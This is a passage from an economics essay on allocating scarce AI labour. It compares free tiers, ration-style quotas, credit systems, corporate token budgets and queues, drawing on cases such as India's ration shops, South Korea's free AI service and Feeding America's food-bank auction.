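*Redistributive Allocation Mechanisms* (Akbarpour, Dworczak and Kominers, 2023) works out when a planner should offer a free or cheap tier beside a market. In the model, a person who pays *t* for a good of quality *q* gains *rq* − *t*, where *r* is their willingness to pay per unit of quality. The planner multiplies each person's gain by a welfare weight λ, the value to society of giving that person one more dollar. The planner values each dollar of revenue at α, which depends on the best use the planner has for it.

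The planner can't see *r* or λ for any individual, and can't just ask, because people would exaggerate their need. The planner does see a label for each person, such as an income bracket, and also has to know how labels, willingness to pay and welfare weights are related across the population.

A free tier is worth having for a group if the group's average welfare weight, λ̄, is higher than α and everybody in the group is willing to pay at least something for the good. People who buy better versions also gain, because a seller can charge them only what the improvement over the free version is worth to them, so giving away the basic version lowers the price of every version above it. The drawback is that the planner can no longer match quality to willingness to pay among those who take the free version, but this loss is small as long as the free tier is small.

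For one simple case Akbarpour and colleagues give the share of goods that should be free. Willingness to pay is spread evenly between <u>r</u> and <u>r</u> + 1, and everybody in the group has the same welfare weight:

$$x = \sqrt{\frac{2\,\underline{r}\,(\bar\lambda-\alpha)}{2\alpha-\bar\lambda}}$$

If α is 1 and <u>r</u> is one half, a third of the goods should be free when a dollar in the group's hands is worth 10 per cent more than a dollar of revenue. The free share rises to half at 20 per cent more, and to all of the goods at 50 per cent more. But if some people in the group put no value on the good, so that <u>r</u> is zero, nothing should be free until a dollar in the group's hands is worth twice as much as a dollar of revenue.

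This result depends heavily on α. If the government can pay cash to the same group, a dollar of revenue is worth at least as much as a dollar in the group's hands, and the argument no longer works. The only remaining reason for a cheap tier is the weaker one that low willingness to pay may itself be a sign of poverty. In the same family of examples, the free share never exceeds about 20 per cent when revenue goes back to the group as cash. The case for a cheap tier also fails when the customers are companies, since public money nearly always has a better use than subsidising them.

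So for AI labour a government would want to know whether people who won't pay for it are poor or just not interested. In the running example it can't tell this from what people spend, because B and C both spend $10, although C has half B's income and twice the need. It can tell them apart by income. If the government gives the 60 free hours only to the two people who earn $50, 30 hours each, the score rises from 24.8 to 26.3, but B, who is not rich either, drops to 7 hours.

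### Whether free users may also buy

So far anyone with free hours could buy more. Public housing usually works differently, since a tenant can't add a privately rented room to a council flat. Kang and Watt (2026), in *Topping Up and Optimal Redistribution*, compare the two designs. Let θ be how much a person demands and ω(θ) the welfare weight of people with that demand. If people must choose between the public offer and the market, the planner can improve on the market whenever

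$$\max_{\theta}\, \omega(\theta) > \alpha$$

If they may use both, the condition is harder to meet:

$$\max_{\hat\theta}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\omega(\theta) \mid \theta \ge \hat\theta\right] > \alpha$$

When people can top up a free service privately, a subsidy aimed at light users also goes to all the heavier users, who take it and buy the rest. The planner therefore has to consider the average welfare weight of everyone above a given level of demand. If the heaviest users are also the neediest, as in disability care, the condition for subsidising the service is the same with or without topping up, so a ban on topping up achieves nothing. If the heaviest users are mostly rich, a ban keeps them out of the free service.

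The running example has some of each, since A and D both want a lot. Suppose free users may not buy, and the 60 reserved hours go to whoever claims them. A won't give up 60 paid hours for a free allowance, so A opts out of the free service without an income check. B, C and D get 20 hours each, and A buys the other 60 at $1.33. The score is 25.1, and D prefers getting 20 hours and keeping all $50 to having 22.5 hours and $41. But D would now pay $1.67 for one more hour and isn't allowed to. The ban would also be hard to enforce for AI, because someone can use one company's free assistant and pay for another's.

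### India's ration shops

India runs the world's largest two-tier system for food and fuel. More than 500,000 shops sell rice, wheat, sugar and kerosene at a low fixed price up to a monthly quota, and households buy anything more on the ordinary market, where it is taxed. About 70 per cent of households use the shops, and the system costs around 1 per cent of GDP. In most states staff identify customers by fingerprint or iris scan, and an electronic record stops a household from buying its quota twice.

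Gadenne (2020), in *Can Rationing Increase Welfare?*, asks for which goods ration shops do better than an ordinary sales tax with an equal cash payment to everyone. A government that cared only about efficiency would never use ration shops, because they make the heaviest buyers face the highest price. But they can be worthwhile for redistribution and for insurance against jumps in local prices.

Gadenne estimated this from a 2011–12 survey of 120,000 households, counting a rupee for a poor household as worth two for anyone else. Quotas did better than a plain tax for kerosene and rice at every level tested, and for wheat at all but the highest. Poor households used nearly as much of these goods as other households but seldom bought very large amounts, so a tax above the quota fell mostly on the better-off. For sugar, quotas did slightly worse than a plain tax, except at low levels. For cooking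 gas they did far worse, because so few poor households used much of it. Insurance made up between 4 and 30 per cent of the gain for rice and almost none of it for kerosene, which takes up very little of a family's budget.

These gains are calculated from a model, and they vanish if the shops lose 5 to 8 per cent more to corruption and administration than cash payments would. They also shrink as a government gets better at identifying the poor, which is how Gadenne explains why rich countries don't have ration shops.

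Poor people might use AI to look things up and fill in forms as much as anyone does, so this kind of AI labour is like rice, and a free tier suits it well. Running dozens of agents is, for now, closer to cooking gas. In the running example, A and B have the same need, yet A buys eight times as much. If people come to depend on agents for ordinary work, more of their use will be like rice, and the right quota will grow.

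### South Korea's AI for All

In July 2026 South Korea's science ministry announced plans to give the whole population a free chatbot with no usage limit, running mainly on Korean models. *Can AI be a public utility?* (Han, 2026) reports that officials compare the ability to use AI to knowing arithmetic or Hangeul, the Korean alphabet, and warn that unequal access could widen economic and social divides.

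On 28 August the ministry picked three groups of companies from six applicants (Nam, 2026, *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public*). SK Telecom leads one and will mainly use its own model, A.X K2, which has 688 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). KT, another telecoms company, leads the second and plans to put its service into shopping and property apps. Kakao leads the third and will offer AI inside its messenger. Naver, the country's largest mobile platform, stayed out, reportedly because it thought the returns were too low for the investment. It already offers free AI services of its own.

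The government is lending the three groups a combined 512 of Nvidia's B200 chips this year. Nam reports that from 2027 it will pay part of the cost of running the service, while Han writes that it plans to cover nationwide operating costs. At least 50 per cent of model use must go to qualifying Korean models and at least another 30 per cent to models from other Korean companies, which leaves at most 20 per cent for foreign ones. Han quotes a policy expert who calls the project "essentially an industrial policy". The quotas support Korean developers, but they also prevent the free tier from simply using whichever model is best.

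The trial was originally planned for September but later moved to October. By September the service had grown from a chatbot into agents that make reservations and payments for people by messenger, phone call or text, according to Nam's *Korea to provide free AI agents for all citizens through messenger, texts* (2026). On 2 December the ministry set the launch for the 15th, while the companies were still doing their final reviews, as reported in The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under govt.-led project to launch Dec. 15* (2026). Some of the agents will connect to government systems. The ministry wants to move on to an agent for every citizen in 2027.

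Can so few chips serve a whole country? Nam (2026), in *'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions*, made an estimate in July for 256 chips, then the planned allocation for each operator:

- One chip writes about 10,000 tokens a second with a medium-sized model of 70 billion parameters, so 256 chips write 2.56 million.
- A user who asks four questions a day and gets 500 tokens for each needs 2,000 tokens a day, or 0.023 a second on average.
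- At the busiest time demand is six times the average, or 0.139 tokens a second per user.
- Dividing 2.56 million by 0.139 gives about 18.4 million daily users.

The 512 chips would therefore serve about 37 million people, more than the 23 million Koreans who use generative AI today. They would serve fewer people if they ran a larger model. If speed fell in proportion to model size, the chips could serve fewer than 4 million people with a model like A.X K2, though speed would fall less for the many large models that use only some of their parameters for each token.

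Agents change the estimate far more. Suppose each user, instead of asking four questions a day, handed over one software task that would take a person an hour. At GPT-5's rate of 100,000 to a million tokens per task, 256 chips could serve 37,000 to 370,000 people instead of 18.4 million. Spreading the work evenly over day and night would multiply those numbers by six. Running at full capacity, all 512 chips would produce about 8,600 tokens a day for each Korean, enough for 30 seconds to five minutes of skilled software work. Booking a restaurant takes much less than that, so there may be enough chips for the first agents. A free agent that did a day's work for everybody would need hundreds or thousands of times as many chips.

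The weakest part of the plan is its promise of unlimited access. Nam points out that free, unlimited access could attract heavy workloads from people who now pay for AI. Without a cap or a price, the service would slow down for everyone, and people with the most patience or the most automated requests would get the most out of it.

Estonia's AI Leap programme, announced in February 2025, set out to give AI tools to about 20,000 upper-secondary pupils and 3,000 teachers from that September. Restricting access to schools makes eligibility easy to check and limits the number of users, but it leaves out most of the people who might need help.

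### Sharing a server fairly

If a free service has no quotas, the software that runs the servers has to divide the capacity. Many servers answer requests in the order they arrive, so a client who sends thousands of requests delays everyone else. Providers often limit requests per minute, but then capacity sits idle at quiet times while a client who has reached the limit waits. Counting requests is also unfair when their sizes differ. *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which one client sends requests of 2,000 tokens and another sends requests of 200, so serving the same number of requests from each gives the first client ten times as many tokens.

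Sheng and colleagues adapted a method that computer networks have long used, called fair queueing. Their Virtual Token Counter keeps a running total for each client:

$$c_i = w_p \times (\text{tokens read}) + w_q \times (\text{tokens written})$$

Written tokens get a higher weight because the model has to produce them one at a time, whereas it can read many at once. Whenever the server has room for another request, it takes one from the waiting client with the lowest total. It updates the totals token by token, since nobody knows in advance how long an answer will be. When a client comes back after a break, the server raises that client's total to roughly the others' level, so clients can't save up priority by staying away.

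While two clients both have requests waiting, the difference in the service they receive never exceeds a fixed limit, however long this continues. That limit depends on the longest allowed request and on how much the server can hold at once, and it is within a factor of two of the best possible. The server is also never idle while anyone is waiting. In the running example, if B uses only 6 of the 60 free hours, A, C and D can have 18 each instead of 15. Network engineers also use weighted versions, which could give D a double share if somebody had established D's need.

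Later work found that people who receive the same number of tokens may not receive equal service, because one can spend much longer waiting. *Equinox* (2025) argues that users' interest in short delays conflicts with operators' interest in keeping the hardware busy, so it keeps a separate counter for each goal. *Token Latency Fairness* (2026) reports that under the Virtual Token Counter, one heavy client can still make another wait up to ten times as long for the first token of an answer, which is only about 25 per cent better than with no fairness rule.

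Like a ration, all these methods depend on each person having only one account. If that condition is met, fair queueing would help a lot in making an uncapped free tier workable, and the operator wouldn't have to predict how much each person will use.

### Whether free has to mean worse

A common objection is that the free tier will get the worst model. A company that sells several versions gains by making the cheapest one worse, because customers who would pay for a better version are then less likely to switch to it. If the same company runs the free service, it has the same motive to make that service worse.

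Akbarpour and colleagues show that when a planner can check who is eligible for a free good and everyone else buys it, the free group should usually get mid-range quality, and the buyers should get both the best and the worst versions. Only average quality matters for the free group, since nobody in it chooses between versions. A wide range is useful among buyers because the best versions bring in the most money and the worst ones discourage people from choosing a cheaper version. For AI, this would mean giving people on low incomes a mid-range model, better than the one in the cheapest paid plan.

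The result doesn't carry over to a free tier that is open to everyone. There, lower quality may be the only thing that persuades A to pay, just as slow public clinics persuade rich patients to go private. But D still has to use the free tier, so the lower quality hurts D.

Better models also use up the budget faster. At OpenAI's prices, the money that buys 15 hours of GPT-5.6 Terra would buy about 150 hours of Luna. As a compromise, the law could require the free model to be as good as the best paid model of a year earlier. If costs keep falling at the rate Epoch AI estimates, each task would by then cost between a tenth and a fifth of what it did when that model was new. A year's delay matters little for a lease or a tax form, but it could matter a lot to D if only the newest models can find the illness. A quality standard also doesn't settle who decides how the free model behaves.

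### Making access a civil right

A government can shrink a free service in any year's budget. Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues (2025) argue in *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* that access to AI should have a firmer legal basis, mainly because companies train AI on knowledge that the public produced over centuries. Patents and copyrights expire because society has a claim on such knowledge, and libraries make it available to people who can't pay. On this view, selling AI only to those who can afford it privatises something everybody helped to make. They add that the European Union's AI Act puts duties on providers but doesn't guarantee anyone access. They call the right intergenerational because it would also limit how much energy the present generation may use on AI.

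The paper predicts that access will shrink as demand outgrows energy and networks, but its evidence is poor. It assumes that 1.47 billion phone users each send 60 AI requests a second at peak, or 88 billion a second in all. Even at one token per request, that would be about 70 times as many tokens as Google was processing in May 2026. Access has grown quickly so far.

The argument from public knowledge doesn't depend on that forecast, and it supports some kind of public claim, though not necessarily a claim to access. If people are owed something for the knowledge they contributed, a cash dividend would compensate them just as well, and it would also reach people who never use AI. Libraries are also an imperfect comparison, because a library can lend the same book hundreds of times for very little, whereas every answer from a model uses chips and power that somebody else could have used.

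A stronger argument for a right to AI labour is that people may need it to exercise their other rights. Someone who can't answer an AI-drafted lawsuit or apply for a benefit through an automated system has lost more than a consumer good, and cash is a poor remedy if the case ends before they find help. Like Tobin's argument about essentials, this supports guaranteeing AI labour for particular purposes rather than in general.

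A court would still need to know how much AI labour the right covers. A right to an equal part of a fixed fraction of national capacity, like the one Altman suggested for the world's tokens, would be easier to enforce than a promise of "equitable access", which could mean almost anything. In the running example, reserving half the capacity would give each person 15 hours, a quarter of what D needs in the best division.

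## Credits that buy only AI labour

Fifteen free hours a week are worth more to people who can have them when they need them. A market handles this by charging more at busy times, but it also gives more to the rich. Credits are meant to keep the higher prices at busy times without favouring the rich. Everyone receives artificial money that buys only AI labour, and spends it at prices that rise for whatever is running short. A has 16 times D's income, but this makes no difference because dollars don't buy credits.

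In a separate case, the weekly capacity is 60 peak hours, during the working day, and 60 off-peak hours, in the evening and at night. A and D need answers during the day, so they value a peak hour at 3 and an off-peak hour at 1. B and C are busy then and use their agents in the evening, so they value a peak hour at 1 and an off-peak hour at 2. If everyone gets 15 hours of each kind, A and D each get a value of 60, and B and C each get 45.

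Now suppose everyone gets 100 credits instead. The operator posts a price for each kind of hour, counts the hours requested and adjusts the prices. At 2 credits an hour, A and D ask for 50 peak hours each and B and C ask for 50 off-peak hours each, so people request 100 hours of each kind when only 60 are available. At 3.33 credits, requests match supply. A and D buy 30 peak hours each, for a value of 90, and B and C buy 30 off-peak hours each, for a value of 60. Everyone still has 30 hours, but all four are better off.

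| Rule | A's value | B's value | C's value | D's value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 hours of each kind | 60 | 45 | 45 | 60 |
| 100 credits each | 90 | 60 | 60 | 90 |
| Money | 160 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The last row assumes the four spend the same sums as in the running example ($80, $10, $10 and $20). A peak hour then costs $1.50 and an off-peak hour 50 cents, and D does worse than under an equal split.

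*Markets are Dead, Long Live Markets* explains that users who set their own priority have a strong incentive to ask for the highest one every time. Credits weaken that incentive because spending extra to prioritize Monday's job leaves fewer for Tuesday's.

### Equal budgets and envy

Economists call this outcome a competitive equilibrium from equal incomes. It consists of a list of prices *p* and a bundle of goods *x<sub>i</sub>* for each person *i*, such that

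$$x_i \text{ maximises } u_i(x) \text{ subject to } p\cdot x \le b, \qquad \sum_i x_i = S$$

Here *u<sub>i</sub>* is the value person *i* puts on a bundle, *b* is the budget, which is the same for everyone, and *S* is the supply of each good. Each person buys the bundle they value most within that budget, and together they buy the entire supply.

In such an equilibrium, nobody prefers another person's bundle to their own. B could have bought A's 30 peak hours, because B had the same 100 credits and faced the same prices. B chose 30 off-peak hours instead, so B must like them at least as much. The same argument applies to any two people with equal budgets, whatever their tastes.

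Everyone also does at least as well as under an equal split. If people spend all their credits, the whole supply costs the sum of their budgets. A quarter of each good then costs one person's budget, so anyone who likes the equal split best can buy it. If nobody buys enough to move prices, the first welfare theorem applies and the outcome is also efficient.

Equal budgets are harder to use when the goods can't be divided. Suppose two students with equal budgets both want the last seat in a course more than anything else. At any price, either both have enough to buy it or neither does. In 2011 the economist Eric Budish showed a way around this: give students very slightly different budgets and let enrolment miss its targets by a little. He proved a limit on the total error that depends on the number of courses but not on the number of students. One student may still envy another's timetable,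 but removing a single course from that timetable would end the envy.

Many business schools already had students bid points for courses. Leftover points were usually worthless after the bidding, and students who put their points on the wrong courses could end up with a poor timetable. In 2013 the Wharton School, a business school in Pennsylvania, replaced its auction with Course Match, a system Budish developed with colleagues there. Students tell the computer how much they value each course and which ones go well together. It then searches for prices and buys every student the best timetable within their budget. Wharton had about 1,700 students and up to 350 courses a term. In a laboratory experiment with 132 Wharton students, Budish and Judd Kessler found that students preferred their timetables under the new method and envied each other less than under the auction, even though they made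 mistakes in reporting what they wanted.

Agent-hours divide easily, so AI credits would mostly avoid the problem of the last seat. People would still have to describe their preferences, which may be harder for AI labour because many don't yet know what they would use it for.

### From Harvard's computer to America's food banks

In 1968 Ivan Sutherland, a pioneer of computer graphics, described an auction in which users of Harvard's PDP-1 computer bid for time with an artificial currency called yen. Each user's allowance depended on the importance of their project, and the price of an hour rose and fell with demand. Sutherland wrote that the auction avoided the swings in use that come with monthly allotments of time. According to *Decentralized Markets versus Central Control* (2011), users learned to bid properly.

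*Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (2025) describes an older experiment at Google in which engineering teams bid for long-term computing quotas. A program raised prices until demand no longer exceeded supply, with lower starting prices for clusters that had spare capacity. Teams moved from crowded clusters to emptier ones. Some paid large premiums to stay where they were, and Google could infer from these premiums how costly it would have been to move them.

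The best evidence comes from food banks. Feeding America, a charity that passes donated food to about 210 regional food banks, used to calculate each one's need from local population and poverty, then offer it food in proportion. It counted a pound of potato chips the same as a pound of peanut butter. The charity didn't know what food banks had in stock, and once offered potatoes to the food bank in Idaho, which already had a warehouse full of them.

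In 2005 it switched to an auction, which Prendergast (2016), one of its designers, describes in *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks*. Food banks receive credits, called shares, in proportion to the same measure of need, and cannot exchange them for money. Twice a day they submit sealed bids for truckloads of food, and the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. At midnight the charity redistributes the shares spent that day among all the food banks, again in proportion to need. Small food banks can borrow shares without interest or bid jointly for a truckload. Prices can be negative, so a food bank can earn shares by taking something that nobody wants.

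Bids soon showed differences in value that the old formula had missed. Prendergast estimates that a pound of cereal cost as many shares as 143 pounds of fresh produce. Food banks with plenty of local donations bought expensive items or left shares unspent, which kept staples cheap for the others. Under the old system, a food bank with 10 per cent more measured need got 10 per cent more food by weight, but under the auction it got only 4.3 per cent more. It used the rest of its advantage to get better food and kept some shares unspent.

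The amount of food passing through the system also grew, from about 220 million pounds a year to 350 million. There was no comparison group, so some of this growth might have happened without the auction. But in the first seven months supply was 50 million pounds above the usual 140 million, and the auction gave food banks a new reason to offer their own surpluses, which earned them shares.

In *Choice by Design*, Altmann used later bids to simulate the old system and estimated that the auction was worth as much as 32.7 per cent more food. On average, 87.9 per cent of food banks were better off. Letting them show how strongly they wanted each load produced 36 per cent of the gain, and offering many loads at once instead of one after another produced another 48 per cent. Food banks that didn't know when the next offer would come had been about three times as willing to accept whatever they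 were offered. An AI operator could get the same benefit by auctioning a whole week's capacity at once.

The food bank auctions were still running in November 2025, when Marketplace (2025) followed a food bank in Missouri that won a truckload of snacks for 3,000 shares but lost the baby formula to a much higher bid. Prendergast warns that successful artificial currencies are very rare, and course bidding is one of the few others. He thinks the food banks' currency works because food arrives every day, there are many bidders, and a food bank that waits will soon see something it wants. AI capacity meets all three conditions. But the average food bank had won more than 500 auctions by 2016, and few households would want to bid often enough to gain that much experience.

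### Saving for a bad week

Credits that last from one week to the next let people shift AI labour towards the times when they need it most. In the earlier example, four people with 100 credits each per week share 120 identical hours. If D spends nothing in the first week, the other three get 40 hours each. In the second week D spends 200 of the 500 credits spent and gets 48 hours, while the others get 24 each. D gets 48 hours in one week instead of 60 spread evenly over two, which is a good trade if D is ill only in the second week.

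If many people save credits for the same week, such as the one before tax returns are due, they can drive up that week's price while capacity in earlier weeks sells at low prices to whoever is still spending. Someone who saves for years could also take most of the capacity for a while. Credits that expire prevent this but encourage people to waste what they have left at the end of the period. Feeding America lets balances last indefinitely and returns spent shares every night, so there is no end-of-month rush. It also adjusts the number of shares each year to match the amount of food, so past prices remain a useful guide to bidding.

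*Robust Resource Allocation via Competitive Subsidies*, by Lin, Fikioris and colleagues, proves a guarantee, in a simple case, on how well a person can do with credits when the others try to outmanoeuvre them. There are *n* people and *T* rounds. In each round, one indivisible item, such as a day's use of a large cluster of chips, can go to one person. Person *i*'s value for the item is between zero and a fixed limit. It is drawn at random each round from a distribution that doesn't change, independently of earlier rounds and of other people's values. Each person has a fair share α<sub>i</sub>, and the shares add up to one.

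Person *i* starts with α<sub>i</sub>*T* credits. In every round each person either asks for the item or doesn't. The operator picks one of those who asked at random, and if *k* people asked, the winner pays

$$\frac{8}{3}\times\frac{k}{k+1}$$

credits. People whose balance has fallen to zero or below can't ask again. Now let *v<sub>i</sub>\** be person *i*'s ideal: the average value per round of winning whenever the item's value is in the top fraction α<sub>i</sub> of that person's own distribution, and at no other time. The theorem covers a person who asks in exactly those rounds. Whatever the others do, that person's average value per round is, in expectation, at least

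$$\left(\frac{5}{8}-\varepsilon_T\right)v_i^*$$

where ε<sub>T</sub> shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows.

With four people and equal shares, D would ask for the cluster on the quarter of days when D needs it most. Over a long period, D gets at least about five-eighths of the value D would get from having the cluster on all those days, even if A, B and C conspire. The winner of a day pays 1.33 credits if nobody else asked for it and 2.13 if all four people asked, because winning a contested day deprives more people.

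Five-eighths is close to the most that can be guaranteed, because people's best days clash. If each of the four wants the cluster on a random quarter of days, nobody wants it on about 32 per cent of days. They can share only the other 68 per cent, so on average they can't get more than 68 per cent of their ideal. With very many people the limit falls to about 63 per cent, just above the 62.5 per cent that Lin and colleagues guarantee. Earlier auctions with credits guaranteed 50 and then 59 per cent.

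If everyone follows this strategy, they finish with unspent credits and would do better to ask more often. For equal shares, Lin and colleagues solve this by raising the payments about 2 per cent and requiring people to ask a minimum number of times. Without the minimum, someone could sit out a few rounds to make the others use up their credits faster. With both changes, the guarantee drops to about 61 per cent, but nobody gains noticeably by abandoning the strategy, and when everyone follows it, each person gets at least 63 per cent.

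The most important assumption for D is that each round is independent of the others. But an illness can last for months, so one bad day makes another more likely. D might spend the whole balance on the first bout and have nothing left for the second.

People may also do better in practice than in the worst case. *Managing Shared Resources in the Datacenter Era* (Zahedi, 2022) describes a token scheme for people who pool their computers, which guarantees each of them at least half of what they would have had by keeping their machines to themselves. In simulations based on records from Google's clusters, everyone got at least 98 per cent of that amount. In a second scheme, users spend a token whenever they get one of a few fast processors instead of a slow one. Its performance gains were on average 1.7 times those of standard fair methods. The same idea could divide access to the best AI model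 while leaving a cheaper one free.

### Token budgets inside companies

Many employers now give their staff budgets that resemble AI credits. A worker can't take unused budget home as pay, and a rich employee can't spend more than a poor one in the same role. Huang, Brookhart and Patel talked to more than 50 companies for *TokenBudgeting* (2026) and found that most set a hard cap, though the amounts varied widely. An aerospace manufacturer allowed $250 a month and a pharmaceutical company $500, while Workday and Stripe allowed about $2,000. A cybersecurity company had softer limits of $800 for junior staff and $1,600 to $4,000 for senior staff, and going over them led to a talk with a manager.

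Budgets often depend on the job. At Salesforce, people who sell to customers or support them get between $100 and $1,000 a month, depending on their role, according to Business of GTM's *Salesforce Memo Sets AI Token Budgets of $100 to $1,000* (2026), and a pilot team stayed under budget. At one airline, a project's budget depends on how much revenue it is expected to bring in, so access is again tied to money, though not to anyone's salary.

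Some limits tightened during 2026. Apple lowered its cap, as Tilo (2026) reported in *Apple lowers employees' AI spending cap*. According to a leaked memo from Accenture, a consulting firm, central funds covered $29 a month per person for Claude, and project budgets covered anything above that. Waterschoot (2026), in *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment*, adds that Accenture denied setting a firm limit. Engineers at Databricks, a software company, still had unlimited budgets in June, according to The Next Web's *The tokenmaxxing era is over. Now companies are ‘tokenminimizing’*.

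These budgets make people economise. Employees at some companies draft their ideas in Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, which doesn't count towards the budget, before spending any of it on Claude or Codex. A travel company made a cheaper Claude model the default, so employees who want the best one now have to select it.

But a token budget, unlike a credit system, has no clearing price. Huang and colleagues found that most employees at many companies never came near their limit, while some heavy users at the aerospace manufacturer used up a month's $250 in four days. With credits and a fixed capacity, the light users' low spending would have lowered the price of AI for the heavy users. Under a dollar cap, low spending only saves the company money, and the heavy users have to ask for an exception.

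People lose the incentive to economise when they gain by spending. A Meta employee built a leaderboard, "Claudeonomics", that tracked the token use of more than 85,000 colleagues and gave the top 250 titles such as "Token Legend" (Munis, 2026). The tracked employees used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. The heaviest user used about 280 billion, some 400 times the average, and people had agents do research for hours just to use up tokens. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* quotes Meta engineers who saw massive waste for little or no result. *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Meta also considered AI use in performance reviews. Amazon scrapped its own leaderboard, and Fortune reports that a senior vice-president there asked staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI".

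Huang and colleagues think the stories about waste are overstated. They blame poor incentives and lax oversight at a few companies, and didn't find the same behaviour at the others they spoke to. That seems plausible, though companies may not admit to their own waste. Their explanation also fits the theory that how people spend credits shows what they want only if spending them means giving up something else. None of these reports compares what staff produced under different budgets, so it is hard to tell whether $250 or $2,000 a month is closer to the right amount.

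### What credits cannot compare

D's spending of credits shows that D prefers day to night, and if credits can be saved, it can also show that this week matters more to D than last week. But like spending in dollars, it can't show that D needs an hour more than A does. If illness made every hour worth ten times as much to D, D would still have 100 credits and buy 30 peak hours. Lin and colleagues make the same point about their model, where people's values aren't comparable because nobody pays with money.

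In the running example all hours are the same, so equal credits without saving lead to the same division as a ration, with a score of 27.2. Larger budgets for people with greater needs would raise the score, if someone could establish those needs. Feeding America partly accounts for need by basing food banks' budgets on population and poverty, which the food banks can't exaggerate, and relies on their bids for the rest. If a government similarly gave C and D twice as many credits as A and B because of their low incomes, C and D would get 40 hours each, A and B would get 20 each, and the score would be 28.1. The score rises only because the poorest people in the example also have the greatest needs, and basing credits on income would not help a well-paid person who fell ill.

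Side payments can make wealth matter again. In the case with two kinds of hours, suppose A secretly pays B in dollars to spend B's 100 credits on hours for A. A then controls half of all the credits, so the price of a peak hour rises to 5 credits and the price of an off-peak hour falls to 1.67. A gets 40 peak hours and D gets 20, so D's value drops from 90 to 60, although D had no part in the deal. C gains, because C can buy all 60 off-peak hours. If everyone made such deals freely, the credits would work much like hours that people can sell for cash. Feeding America has only about 210 food banks to watch, and they receive truckloads of food, but stopping side payments among millions of people would be as hard as stopping those people from reselling a ration.

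## Queues and waiting lists

People with credits give up one kind of AI labour to get more of another, while people in a queue give up time. Suppose the company hands out its 120 agent-hours free at a counter. The four people want far more than 120 hours, so a line forms and grows until the wait deters enough demand that the remainder is no more than 120 hours. Barzel (1974) gave the standard account of how waiting can ration a good in place of a price, in *A Theory of Rationing by Waiting*. Lecture notes on it from Clemson University (2005) describe queuing as working for a good by standing in line. A second counter wouldn't shorten the wait for long, because there would still be only 120 hours to hand out.

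The four people have different amounts of spare time. If they spend it as they spend money, each waits in the queue for a share of it equal to their need weight divided by ten. Together they wait 30 hours, so each agent-hour requires 15 minutes of waiting.

| Person | Spare hours a week | Hours spent waiting | Agent-hours received | Best division |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 1 | 4 | 15 |
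| B | 50 | 5 | 20 | 15 |
| C | 20 | 4 | 16 | 30 |
| D | 50 | 20 | 80 | 60 |
| Total | 130 | 30 | 120 | 120 |

The queue scores 27.5, compared with 23.3 for the market, mainly because D gets four times as many hours as in the market. The queue also protects D when A's demand rises. If A falls ill and A's need weight rises to 4, the wait per agent-hour increases to 16.5 minutes, but D still gets 73 hours.

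The economists Nichols, Smolensky and Tideman argued in 1971 that waiting could steer public services towards the poor, whose time usually earns less. But waiting favours people with more free time, who may not have the greatest need, much as prices favour people with more money. C needs AI labour twice as much as B but gets less, because C has 20 spare hours and B has 50.

If AI took over most paid work, people's spare time might become more equal. With 50 spare hours a week each, the four would wait 5, 5, 10 and 20 hours and receive 15, 15, 30 and 60 agent-hours, which is the best division. But between them they would spend 40 hours a week in line.

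The main argument against queues is the time people spend waiting. The $120 that people pay in the market goes to the company, which can build more capacity with it, but nobody benefits from the 30 hours spent in a queue. An equal ration scores 27.2 with no waiting. The queue's small advantage over the ration is worth about as much as four extra agent-hours, but it requires 30 hours of waiting.

### What petrol queues cost

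Marginal Revolution University's *Price Ceilings* gives an example of the waste from queueing. A driver who values time at $10 an hour waits an hour to buy 20 gallons of petrol at a controlled price of $1 a gallon. The petrol costs the driver $30 in all, but the station receives only $20.

American petrol price controls in 1979 and 1980 let economists measure how much drivers valued their time. The controls applied firm by firm, so nearby stations charged different prices, according to *Market behavior under partial price controls*. Plausibly Exogenous' *Value of Time* (2024) describes how drivers in spring 1980 could queue for cheap petrol or pay more elsewhere without waiting. A driver who waits half an hour to save $5 evidently values the time at no more than $10 an hour, while one who pays the extra $5 to avoid the wait values it at $10 an hour or more. From the choices of 170 drivers,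 Robert Deacon and Jon Sonstelie estimated that people valued an hour in line at about 78 per cent of their gross hourly wage.

The queues wasted more than the time spent waiting. Deacon and Sonstelie (1989), in *The Welfare Costs of Rationing by Waiting*, point out that drivers bought more petrol per visit to make each wait worthwhile. This made sense for each driver, but the waits then grew longer until demand fell back to match supply. Drivers as a group saved no time and had the extra trouble of buying in larger amounts. Deacon and Sonstelie estimate that for every $100 the price controls transferred from sellers to buyers, drivers gave up $116 worth of time and trouble competing for the cheap petrol.

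In *The Value of Time in the United States*, Goldszmidt, List and colleagues (2020) found a similar value of time in a much larger experiment. The ride company Lyft randomly varied the prices and waits it showed to 3.7 million customers in 13 cities. Customers valued an hour of waiting at about $19, or three-quarters of the average after-tax wage, and at more in cities with higher wages. At that rate, the 30 hours in the running example would be worth $570, compared with the $120 people pay in the market. Waiting is the greater loss for anyone who values their time at more than $4 an hour.

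These estimates probably overstate the cost of waiting for AI, because people can do other things while they wait. Lyft's customers could often do so too, but drivers in a petrol queue had to keep moving their cars forward.

### Waiting lists and the order of service

The main drawback of a waiting list is that help comes late, since people don't have to stand in line. The delay deters people whose need won't last or who can find help elsewhere. It may also discourage people with milder needs more than those with serious ones. *Who responds to longer wait times?* found that when the predicted wait rose by half an hour, the number of waiting patients fell by 15 per cent at urgent-care centres but by only 2 per cent at emergency departments. This may be partly because emergency patients have few alternatives.

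But a list that serves people in order of arrival works badly when a need is serious and sudden. If D's illness gets worse every week, a place three months from now may be worthless to D, while A, who is only curious, loses nothing by waiting. Everyone also has a reason to sign up before they need anything. Hospitals avoid some of these problems by having nurses judge urgency, but that means someone has to assess need instead of relying on the wait alone.

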